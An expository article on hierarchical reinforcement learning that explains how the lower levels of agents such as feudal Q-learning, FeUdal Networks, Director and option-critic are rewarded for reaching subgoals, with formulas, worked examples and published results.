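# Subgoals as rewards for the lower levels of hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

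## What does the lower level of a hierarchical agent learn to pursue?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. A higher level chooses an intermediate target, the subgoal, and a lower level works out which actions reach it. In many such designs, the lower level earns its own reward for reaching the subgoal, whether or not that helps with the larger job. The lower level then learns to pursue the subgoal as an end, although the higher level chose it as a means. The conference paper *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992, usually cited as 1993) made this arrangement a principle and gave reasons for it.

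### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In a maze, the state could be the agent's square, an action could be one step north, and the reward could be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

The agent learns to maximise the reward it collects over time, and this total is the return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from time t is

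G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fifth step adds 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, to the return. A shorter route to the same reward therefore yields a higher return.

An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Reward and value can differ greatly. Picking up a key may bring no immediate reward, but the state of holding the key has a high value because the key opens a door with a reward behind it. A flat agent, which has one policy, one reward and no built-in levels, can therefore learn to pursue something like a means to an end, such as getting the key, even when it gets no reward for that step.

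Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is the method behind the experiments below. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), one for each state s and action a. Each number estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that brings reward r and new state s′, the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

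The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. In this basic form, each correction carries value back only one step along the path to the reward. If the reward is hundreds of steps away, the value estimates for the early part of the path stay uninformative for a long time.

Because the reward determines what an agent learns, the usual advice is to reward only the desired outcome. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers of hierarchical agents deliberately depart from this advice by rewarding the lower levels for reaching subgoals.

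### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. The usual reference for the distinction is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of very capable artificial agents. Bostrom calls terminal goals "final goals" and equates them with an agent's purposes. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, which adopts his term, defines final goals as the ultimate objectives at which an agent aims.

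Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This reason does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns more. For example, someone walking to the shop to buy milk will turn back on hearing that there is milk in the fridge, while someone walking for its own sake will keep going.

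The terms "terminal goal" and "instrumental goal" describe planners with beliefs and purposes, and a program that fills in a table of numbers is much simpler. The nearest counterpart to a goal in reinforcement learning is the reward. Whatever is rewarded corresponds to a terminal goal, and whatever has value only because it leads to reward corresponds to an instrumental one. This translation works tolerably for a flat agent but becomes awkward when a single agent contains two learners, each with its own reward.

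### A two-level agent, step by step

The higher level of a hierarchical agent is called the manager, and the lower level is called the worker. Both are parts of one program, typically two policies, and the names don't imply that either has an inner life. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reward signals. The environment gives the task reward for the job that the designers built the whole agent to do. The agent itself generates the subgoal reward, which the worker receives for reaching its subgoal. Papers also call the subgoal reward intrinsic reward or pseudo-reward.

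*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) illustrates the usual cycle. The manager observes the state and issues a subgoal. For the next c steps, the worker chooses each action based on the current state and that subgoal. The manager then observes the new state and issues the next subgoal. In *S3*, a subgoal is a displacement, so if the agent starts in state s and the manager issues g, the worker's target is s + g. The worker's reward is minus the distance between the target and the state it reaches, so the highest possible reward is 0, for reaching the target exactly. The manager learns from the environment's reward, to which *S3* adds a term that favours subgoals the worker can reach reliably.

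Other designs use a cruder signal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) gives the standard feudal form, in which the worker receives a reward of 1 when the state equals the subgoal and 0 otherwise. In other hierarchies, the manager picks from a list of options, which are ways of behaving that each have a rule for when to stop.

The worker experiences the manager as part of its environment. It observes the subgoal and receives its reward from outside, and it cannot change either at will. The worker carries out the manager's actions, much as limbs would. Each of those actions is a command, and the next c steps are its result. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the combined system as an agent that sets goals for an instance of itself.

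The worker's goals, if it has any, therefore depend on the subgoal it is given. Its policy takes the subgoal as an input, and training shapes what it does under each subgoal it receives. Given "fetch the key", it goes for the key, and given "go to the door", the same network or table makes it walk to the door.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton modelled their system on a feudal estate. Each manager has absolute power over the sub-managers below it, setting their tasks and rewarding and punishing them. The manager answers to a super-manager, and only the lowest level acts in the world. A manager could in principle choose among sub-managers as well as set their tasks, but Dayan and Hinton studied the case with only one possible active sub-manager at each level, so the manager chooses only the task.

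A sub-manager receives each order as an extra input and learns which behaviour earns reward while that input is present, so it doesn't need to understand its orders at the start. After learning, according to Dayan and Hinton, an order's meaning is its effect on what the sub-manager does next.

Reward hiding, the first of their two principles, requires a manager to reward a sub-manager for carrying out the manager's order, even if this doesn't satisfy the order that the manager itself received. A sub-manager that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager wanted. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, describes the same idea in terms of the environment's reward, which only the top manager sees.

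The companion principle is information hiding. A manager observes the state only at the level of detail its own tasks require. A sub-manager does not know what the super-manager asked of its manager, and the super-manager does not know how its manager did the job. Managers do need to know when a task counts as done and what it took to complete. A worker that cannot observe what its subgoal is for cannot check whether the subgoal still serves that purpose. Dayan and Hinton partly concede this, noting that a sub-manager that knew the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager knew everything above it, each would face a problem as large as the original one, which would remove the benefit of the hierarchy.

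#### The maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze with a hidden goal and a U-shaped barrier. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each region at each level. The small version they use for illustration has four levels, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 regions.

The possible orders are the four compass moves and an order, written as an asterisk, to search for the goal within the current region. The top level can only order a search, because there is no other region to go to, and the lowest level can only move, because a single square contains no smaller regions. The agent is always acting at every level at once. For example, it may be searching the whole maze, heading east to the neighbouring quarter, going south within its current quarter, and stepping north to get round a wall. After giving an order,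 a manager regains control only when the agent's position changes at that manager's resolution.

Each manager keeps Q-values for the orders it can give. These values depend on the agent's location at the next finer grain and on the order the manager has received from above, and they reflect the length of the path. When a step moves the agent from one region to another at some level, the program updates the Q-values there only if the levels below had been ordered to make that move. Managers, in the authors' phrase, should learn only from "the honest labour of sub-managers". Without this rule, a manager would credit its order with results that came from disobedience or luck. The rule also makes a time-out necessary, since a sub-manager may receive an order it cannot fulfil, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region.

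In their main comparison, Dayan and Hinton trained the feudal system and ordinary flat Q-learning on a maze of 32 by 32 squares and tracked the number of steps to the goal, averaged over all test positions. The feudal system was slower at first. Many of its early moves carried out no order, so the higher levels learned nothing from them, and the system had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. Later it learned much more quickly than the flat system. Dayan and Hinton attributed this to better exploration, because once the agent settles at a high level on one part of the maze, it can go straight there. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the advantage appears earlier as the task gets more complex. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal. The lower levels had still learned how to move around the maze, and the system explored efficiently once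 it had slowly learned to stop searching the old place.

These results come from one family of mazes, and Dayan and Hinton say that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that the results should be read with care. They report that most of the trained system's moves were correct except on the right-hand side of the barrier, where some were clearly worse than the alternative. In one square near the edge of the maze, the system went north although south was better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how the space was divided, which is plausible because orders refer to whole regions, and a route that suits a region in general can be wrong for a particular square in it.

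### The key and the chest

A smaller example shows the effect of reward hiding on its own. Suppose the task gives a reward of 10 for opening a chest. The manager sets the worker the subgoal of fetching a key, and the worker gets a reward of 1 if it does so. Keys are a common example in the field. Klissarov and colleagues, for instance, use a video-game key that unlocks a door to illustrate a state worth making into a subgoal. There are four possible outcomes.

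| Key fetched? | Chest opened? | Subgoal reward to the worker | Task reward to the manager | Do the rewards agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 10 | Yes, both pay |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 | No |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Yes, neither pays |

The worker can fetch the key while the chest stays shut, either because the key fits some other lock or because fetching it used up the time. Training then reinforces the worker's key-fetching and lowers the manager's estimate of the value of giving that order. Both updates are correct because the two levels are trained on different rewards.

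The chest can also open without the key, for example if it was never locked and the worker bumped against the lid. The agent as a whole then receives the reward of 10, but the worker gets nothing. Under the rule from the maze, the manager learns nothing about its order either, because the worker did not carry it out. A flat Q-learner would have raised the value of the moves that led to the 10. The feudal agent forgoes learning from this success so that the manager's estimate of each order reflects only the times the worker carried it out.

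More training does not remove these disagreements. Diogo Carvalho and two colleagues proved in 2023 that Q-learning in a feudal hierarchy converges to the correct solution at every level, according to an AIhub article by Carvalho. For the worker, though, a correct solution is a policy that collects the most subgoal reward, so a fully trained worker still earns its 1 for a useless key. A trained manager can stop setting the key as a subgoal.

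### Why reward a worker for a useless key?

Dayan and Hinton favor reward hiding because the manager still sets poor subgoals early in learning. A sub-manager can learn to reach these subgoals even when the manager was mistaken to set them. Low-level managers can therefore become quite competent before the system has reached the top-level goal even once.

Suppose an untrained agent finds the key by chance in one attempt out of 20 and, once it has the key, opens a locked chest in one attempt out of 20. The task reward then arrives about once in 400 attempts, while the subgoal reward for getting the key arrives once in 20. A worker that learned only from the task reward would have very little feedback to learn from.

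If the worker obeys an order to bring the right key to the wrong chest, the mistake is in the order. Withholding the worker's reward would teach it to stop fetching keys, and it would then fetch them badly when the manager later gave a sensible order. The maze experiment lends this some support, because when the goal moved, the skills the lower levels had learned for the old goal remained useful for the new one. Dayan and Hinton add that the feudal system learned to carry out large moves it never needed for the current goal, while flat Q-learning concentrated entirely on its one target.

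The authors admit that the design can be very inefficient when the task never changes, because each sub-manager has to learn every task its manager sets, even inappropriate ones. They expect the method to be useful mainly where tasks vary.

A hierarchy can also learn without reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton cite J. W. Jameson, who in 1992 built two systems for balancing a pole. In one, the lower level learned from how closely it followed its commands, and in the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both systems learned very effectively. Later designers have often mixed the signals, as *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does by letting the worker keep the environment's reward. A delivery system in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) gives its worker a shared global reward plus a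 bonus or penalty depending on whether it matches the manager's choice of vehicle. In the key example, a worker with mixed rewards would get some reward for the chest that opened by accident, but it could still be rewarded for the useless key.

Dayan and Hinton conclude that, in place of a single external schedule of rewards, the rat's mind now contains "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for training animals with rewards. This separation could help a designer tell means from ends. A flat agent stores the values of the key and the chest in one table, while in a feudal agent the designer can identify which level is responsible for the chest and which fetches keys on request. But the feudal agent also contains a learner that is rewarded for getting the key even when no chest opens, and every further subgoal gives that learner something else to pursue.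 The separation may make the line between means and ends clearer, or it may add ends that can come into conflict.

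## How do feudal networks turn a manager's means into a worker's reward?

Dayan and Hinton drew the regions of their maze by hand, so every order had a meaning before learning began. In a video game, the agent receives a screen of pixels without such regions, so it needs another way to define subgoals. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander Vezhnevets and six colleagues at DeepMind describe a system called FuN, in which the agent works out its own subgoals while it plays.

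FuN is a neural network, a chain of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a program computes the gradient of a score, which shows how the score would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to raise the score. FuN's manager and worker differ largely in which gradients reach their weights.

### A subgoal as a direction

At each time step t, the first layers of the network turn the screen into a summary that both levels share. The manager uses this summary to compute a vector s(t), called the latent state because nobody specified what its numbers stand for. It then outputs the subgoal g(t), another vector, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

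The worker adds up the last c subgoals (c was 10 in the experiments) and passes the sum through a linear map, which yields 16 numbers w(t). It also computes 16 numbers for every available action, and these form the rows of a matrix U(t). Multiplying the two gives one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(t) = softmax(U(t) w(t))

The linear map has no constant term, so it cannot produce the same non-zero output whatever the manager sends. This stops the worker from learning to ignore its subgoals. The manager issues a new subgoal at every step, but the worker sums the last ten, so its instructions change gradually.

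Vezhnevets and colleagues give two reasons for using directions instead of destinations as subgoals. A worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and the same direction, such as up for a swimmer who needs air, can be useful in many situations. FuN's worker can move any distance in the given direction, whereas the displacements that Srivastava and Jerath use as subgoals also specify how far to go.

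### The manager's update and the worker's reward

Both levels learn from cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

If the subgoal points due east and the latent state moves 3 units east and 4 north, the state ends up 5 units from where it started, and the cosine of the angle between its movement and the subgoal is 3/5, or 0.6.

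The manager's update combines this measure with the task reward:

update to g(t) = Adv(t) × ∇ cos(s(t+c) − s(t), g(t)), where Adv(t) = G(t) − V(t)

G(t) is the task return from time t, and V(t) is the manager's estimate of that return. The difference, G(t) − V(t), is called the advantage, and it is positive when the return is higher than estimated. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the manager's weights. After c steps, the program turns the subgoal for such situations towards the direction in which the latent state moved if the advantage is positive, and away from it if the advantage is negative.

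Unlike the managers in Dayan and Hinton's maze, FuN's manager also learns when the worker doesn't follow its subgoal. If the subgoal points east but the worker drifts north and earns a reward, the update shifts the next subgoal towards north. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify this shortcut by treating the manager as if it chose where the latent state will be c steps later. They show that the update is the correct gradient if the probability of the worker moving in a given direction is proportional to the exponential of the cosine of the angle between that direction and the subgoal. The worker's training pushes its movements towards this distribution, though they may be far from it early in learning.

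The program holds the latent states fixed when it computes this gradient. Otherwise, training could raise the cosine by changing how the network represents the game instead of improving the manager's directions.

The worker's subgoal reward is

r(t) = (1/c) × [cos(s(t) − s(t−1), g(t−1)) + … + cos(s(t) − s(t−c), g(t−c))]

With c at 10, the reward at step 50 is the average of ten cosine similarities. Each one compares the movement since an earlier step, from step 49 back to step 40, with the subgoal set at that step. The task return does not appear in this formula, although the manager picked the direction to increase that return.

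### Why the gradient stops between the levels

Every part of FuN is differentiable, so a designer could train the whole network end to end, letting gradients from the worker's actions flow back into the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues reject this because it would deprive the subgoals of meaning and make them "just internal latent variables". Training would set the subgoal g to whatever vector made the worker's next action slightly better. That vector would not have to correspond to any movement of the latent state, so it would make no sense to ask whether the worker had achieved it, and there would be nothing to base a subgoal reward on.

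Feudal networks block the gradient from the worker to the manager through the subgoals. Only the manager's own update changes its weights for choosing subgoals, and the worker treats each subgoal as given. The worker's gradients do train the linear map that is applied to the subgoals, so the worker learns how to use them.

To test this choice, the team trained a "non-feudal" FuN with the same architecture, but let gradients flow from worker to manager and gave the worker no subgoal reward. It scored clearly worse. The result does not show which of the two changes mattered, and game scores do not measure whether the subgoals are meaningful.

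The pictures of what the agent learned are more direct evidence about what the subgoals mean. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the team found for each subgoal the later frame that best matched its direction. The matches clustered at useful waypoints, including two near the ladder and the key that earlier researchers had hand-picked as subgoals. In the submarine game Seaquest, the team gave the worker a single subgoal for a whole episode. The submarine stayed in different areas under different subgoals, and under one it went up for oxygen.

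### How much task reward will the worker give up?

The worker maximises G(t) + αG_sub(t), where G(t) is its return from the task reward, G_sub(t) is its return from subgoal rewards, and α is a weight the designers choose. At α = 0 the worker maximises only the task return, and as α grows, training comes closer to full reward hiding.

Suppose the worker has two actions, and only their immediate rewards matter. Action A matches the subgoal exactly (cosine 1) but earns no task reward. Action B matches it less well (cosine 0.6) but earns a task reward of 0.1.

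| α | Total for A: α × 1 | Total for B: 0.1 + α × 0.6 | Better for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |

When the coefficient is above 0.25, the worker gives up task reward to follow its subgoal more closely. In general, the threshold is the loss in task reward divided by the gain in cosine similarity, which here is 0.1/0.4. *HERAKLES* (2025) reimplements FuN with a coefficient of 0.5, and at that value this worker would choose A.

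Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α, the weight on the subgoal reward, at random between 0 and 1 and clipped the Atari games' rewards to between −1 and 1. At α = 1, the worker's reward for following a subgoal perfectly for one step therefore equals the largest task reward it could get in a step. The worker also receives subgoal rewards at every step, while in some games task rewards are hundreds of steps apart, so most of its reward can come from following subgoals even when α is small.

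The manager and worker can give the same task reward different weights because they may use different discount factors. For Montezuma's Revenge, the discount factor was 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager, so a task reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight for the worker and 90 per cent for the manager.

### The results of 2017

The team compared FuN with a flat agent of about the same size, built on an LSTM (a type of network with a memory). They trained each method 100 times with randomly drawn settings and plotted the average score of the best five agents. This average reflects how well a method can perform with settings that suit it more than how it performs in a typical run.

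Montezuma's Revenge is full of lethal traps, and the first reward comes only when the player picks up a key. The flat agent needed more than 300 million training steps to solve the first room, which gave it a score of 400, and it stayed at that score until about 900 million steps. FuN solved the room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600.

FuN did much better than the flat agent on Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar and Enduro, and its best version beat every other agent on Frostbite by a factor of seven. The two agents tied on Hero and Space Invaders, and the flat agent won on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Its best results on Seaquest and Breakout came with a low discount factor, which suggests that planning far ahead matters little in those games. On memory tasks in a 3D environment, FuN learned faster and reached higher final scores.

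Vezhnevets and colleagues also compared FuN with option-critic, which learns its options and how to choose among them at the same time. After 200 million steps, FuN's score was similar to option-critic's on Seaquest, double on Ms. Pacman, more than triple on Zaxxon and over 20 times as high on Asterix. The team took option-critic's scores from its original paper, where they were close to those of DQN, an older flat agent. FuN was built on a training method that was already much stronger than DQN, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from explicit subgoals.

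The best value of α, the weight on the worker's reward for following the manager's goals, seems to depend on the game. In scatter plots of score against α, agents with a higher α clearly scored better on Gravitar and Amidar, while on other games the best value could lie below 1.

The most direct test of reward hiding was a purely feudal FuN, whose worker received only the subgoal reward. It performed better than the non-feudal version, a version whose subgoals were destinations instead of directions, and a version that trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient. It performed worse than the full system, so hiding the task reward hurt performance in these games, though less than giving up the feudal way of training the manager did.

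One further experiment suggests that the manager's choices can remain useful when the worker changes. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. The team took a FuN agent trained this way, adjusted its time settings and trained it further without the repeats, so that the worker had to produce the same movements from finer actions. The transferred agent beat every other method, including a FuN agent trained from scratch. It benefited from its earlier training in every game tested, while the flat agent benefited in only one.

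### Director's worker never sees the task reward

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that FuN gave its worker the task reward, which leaves the manager's contribution in doubt. This objection is fair, since a worker with access to the task reward might learn the task by itself. They also say that FuN showed no clear benefit over the LSTM agent, which is hard to reconcile with the Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite scores. Their own system, Director, gives its worker no task reward.

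Director first learns a world model, a network that predicts how its own compressed description of the screen will change. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a target state in this description. The manager maximises the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The worker's reward at each step is

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of |g| and |s|

Here g is the target and s is the state the worker has just reached. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so a state that points in the same direction as the target but is half as long earns 0.5.

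The extra factor removes one way for the worker to exploit the difference between earning the subgoal reward and reaching the subgoal. Hafner and colleagues explain that with a plain cosine, the worker would gain by staying near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement is enough to face any target. It could then collect its reward without bringing about anything the manager had asked for.

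Director was tested mainly on tasks with very sparse rewards. In four mazes, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate by its own camera and joint readings, with a reward only at the destination. Director learned to reach the destination in all four mazes, whereas the flat agent DreamerV2 did so only in the smallest. In another set of tasks, the agent had to step on between three and six coloured pads in the right order. Director solved every version, while a flat agent with an exploration bonus failed completely with six pads. A worker can therefore learn useful behaviour on long tasks without receiving the task reward.

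On standard benchmarks, which require less planning, Hafner and colleagues also trained a version whose worker received both rewards, with weights of 1 on the subgoal return and 0.5 on the task return. The version without task reward learned a wide range of Atari games and control tasks but performed somewhat worse than DreamerV2. Adding the task reward closed the gap, and the median score relative to humans on 55 Atari games exceeded DreamerV2's. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the manager's subgoals can be too coarse to specify fine details, which a worker with task reward can fill in.

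The world model can decode Director's subgoals into images, and some of these show how little a manager may need to specify. In Pong, the manager's subgoal is a screen with a higher score, which the worker reaches by beating the opponent. The worker still receives no task reward, but here its subgoal is close to the task itself.

In an experiment in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training also converged faster when the worker received some task reward, with an adjustable weight, on top of its subgoal reward than when it received none. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the manager's advantage as the worker's reward. It proves that workers that each maximise their own objective under this scheme also maximise the global one. The proof treats the hierarchy as fixed, and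 the three-level version suits only cooperative problems.

### Are the gains due to the manager?

A hierarchical agent may do well for reasons that have little to do with its manager choosing good means. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, such as walking round a U-shaped corridor or pushing a block to a target. Flat agents made almost no progress. The best hierarchical agent was HIRO, whose worker earns only a subgoal reward, which falls as the worker gets farther from a target position. The paper divides the supposed benefits of hierarchy into four.

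| Supposed benefit | Finding |
|---|---|
| Each of the manager's decisions covers many steps, so rewards inform earlier choices sooner | Matters only because the manager learns from rewards summed over several steps, which a flat agent can do too |
| A subgoal keeps the agent on one course for many steps, so it explores further | Matters, and helps flat agents too |
| Values are easier to learn for positions than for the forces on each joint | Negligible |
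| Trying out random positions is more informative than trying out random joint forces | Matters, and helps flat agents too |

One experiment separated learning from exploration by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent took 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. With rewards summed over three steps, it came close to HIRO on all four tasks and fell slightly behind on one, so it did not need a hierarchy once it had good experience to learn from.

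They then removed the manager. In a method called Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learned to maximise task reward and another learned to reach randomly chosen positions. The program switched between them at intervals, picking the second agent 20 per cent of the time, and both learned from the combined experience. The method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. So did another method, which switched at random among five flat agents that all pursued the task reward.

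No manager chose the random positions in Explore & Exploit for their value to the task, so they are not means to anything. Reaching them still helped the other agent, because doing so took the robot to places it would otherwise have missed. Likewise, in the useless-key example, learning to fetch a key could help even if the key opens nothing.

Nachum and colleagues did find that separate networks helped. When they merged the networks for reaching positions and for solving the task into one network with several outputs, performance dropped consistently, with or without a manager. They caution that they studied only a few hierarchical designs on a narrow set of tasks and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. They also used the robot's x and y coordinates as the subgoal space, whereas FuN has to learn its own. Director offers some support for the focus on exploration, because its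 manager succeeded in the robot maze only with the bonus for unfamiliar states.

### Tests without exploration

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical agents do very well in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot explore. This suggests that hierarchy helps with more than exploration. Their main example is HIQL, which learns how close each state is to any given goal and derives both a manager and a worker from that single value function. In one large maze, HIQL succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for GCIVL, a flat agent that learns values in a similar way.

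Part of the reason is that a single step makes almost no difference to reaching a distant goal, so errors in the value estimates hide the difference between good and bad actions. With a nearby subgoal, the difference is much clearer. When Zhou and Kao gave a flat agent these clearer comparisons, its success rate rose to 55 per cent, still far below HIQL's. They argue that the remaining gap comes from the data. A recorded action is more likely to be a good way of reaching a state a few steps later in the same recording than of reaching a distant goal.

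SAW uses subgoals only for training. It first trains a policy to reach nearby subgoals, and then trains a flat policy to imitate it, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to the task's goal. The finished agent has no manager, receives no subgoals and pursues only the task's goal. In the largest maze with a simulated humanoid, SAW succeeded 35 per cent of the time and HIQL 12 per cent, although HIQL was a few points ahead on some other tasks.

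In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) examine what happens when the manager picks a bad subgoal. HIQL's worker "blindly executes" it without considering the task's goal. The paper compares HIQL with SAW, two flat agents and its own system, CoGHP. The figures are average success rates in per cent over eight training runs.

| Task | GCIVL (flat) | GCIQL (flat) | HIQL (manager and worker) | SAW (flat, trained with subgoals) | CoGHP |
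|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16 | 34 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 71 | 99 | 41 | 77 | 97 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 9 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 42 |
| Robot arm, several objects in sequence | 42 | 51 | 38 | 63 | 78 |

In the mazes, HIQL easily beats both flat agents. With one cube it loses to both, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the worker's lack of information about where the cube must finally go. The gap between 41 and 99 per cent probably overstates the effect of this missing information, because GCIVL, which learns values in a way closer to HIQL's, reached 71 per cent. Zhou and Kao also found that the settings for value learning strongly affect results on a similar one-cube task, where changing them raised SAW's success rate from 32 to 72 per cent.

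CoGHP replaces the separate manager and worker with a single network that produces a chain of subgoals, starting with the one farthest from the agent's current state, and then an action. The network has the task's goal as an input throughout, and gradients can flow across the whole chain. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected this kind of training to strip subgoals of their meaning. CoGHP's subgoals stay meaningful because each one is trained to match a state that occurred later in the recording. When Choi and colleagues decoded the subgoals for a giant maze, the points lay on or near the best route. Blocking the gradient is therefore not the only way to keep subgoals meaningful.

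Even in CoGHP, an action is evaluated during training by its progress towards the nearest subgoal, but the part of the network that chooses the action also has information about what that subgoal is for.

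## Do options have goals of their own?

The workers described so far all receive subgoals, and some also receive the task reward. In another family of hierarchical agents, the manager picks from a list of options. An option doesn't need a subgoal, and in some agents every option learns from the task reward alone.

### The parts of an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

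- the initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- the policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs
- the stopping rule β, where β(s) is the probability that the option stops on arriving in state s

For an option that opens a door, the initiation set I contains the states in which a door is present, the policy π reaches for the knob and turns it, and the termination probability β is 1 once the door is open.

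When the manager starts an option, the option's policy picks an action and the environment moves to a new state s′. The option then stops with probability β(s′), or else its policy picks the next action. An option with β = 0.1 in every state lasts ten steps on average. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

The manager is a policy over options, which gives the probability of starting each available option in each state. It values an option by the task reward that follows:

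Q(s, o) = E[R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γᵏ⁻¹R(t+k) + γᵏV(s(t+k))]

Here k is the number of steps for which option o runs, V(s(t+k)) is the value of the state where it stops, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. If an option runs for three steps without reward and stops in a state worth 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the option is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. The manager can treat the option as one long action, and Sutton and colleagues show that Q-learning needs little change to work with options.

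None of an option's three parts is a goal. The stopping rule, β, comes closest, but an option can also stop because it has failed. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger stops when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. β is 1 in both cases, so nothing in the definition marks docking as the better outcome.

### Hallways in a four-room grid

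Sutton and colleagues illustrate options with a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other directions otherwise. Each room has two options, one for each hallway. Each option's policy follows a shortest path to its hallway, and the option stops as soon as the agent leaves the room.

Sutton and colleagues designed these options by hand, so no option received a reward for reaching a hallway, and the agent only had to learn which option to choose. When the goal was in a hallway, agents with these options reached it much sooner than an agent limited to single steps, even in the first episode. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent limited to the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could take single steps, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between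 hallways.

A designer who doesn't know the shortest path can let the option learn it by giving its policy a subgoal reward for reaching the hallway. Sutton and colleagues propose subgoals as a way to improve existing options and learn new ones. An option trained this way has something like a goal of its own, since training makes it better at reaching the hallway whether or not that helps with the task. But the policy it learns may be identical to the one a designer would write by hand, so the goal lies in the reward that trains the option, which is not part of the option.

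### Option-critic trains everything on the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) trains options without subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent then learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and the manager's choices at the same time from the task reward.

In state s, the update to the policy of option o is

update to π = ∇π(a | s, o) × Q(s, o, a), summed over all actions a

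Q(s, o, a) is the expected task return if the agent takes action a in state s while option o is running, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights of the option's policy. The update makes actions with a high task return more likely. That return includes rewards received after the option stops and another takes over.

In the key-and-chest example, a worker rewarded only for fetching the key gets no reward when the agent happens to find an unlocked chest. In option-critic, the reward of 10 for opening the chest makes the moves that led to it more likely next time, even if another option was running when the chest opened. Bacon and colleagues criticise subgoal methods for not accounting for how a change in one option affects the return of the whole agent.

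The stopping rule has a gradient of its own. When the agent arrives in state s′ with option o running, the update is

update to β = −∇β(s′, o) × [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with the option, V(s′) is the value of choosing afresh, and ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the weights of the stopping rule. If continuing is worth 4 and choosing afresh is worth 5, the bracket is −1. The two minus signs cancel, so stopping becomes more likely, which raises the expected return. With a stopping probability of 0.2, arriving in s′ is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, and with a probability of 0.6 it is worth 4.6. Sutton and colleagues had used the same comparison to decide when to interrupt an option.

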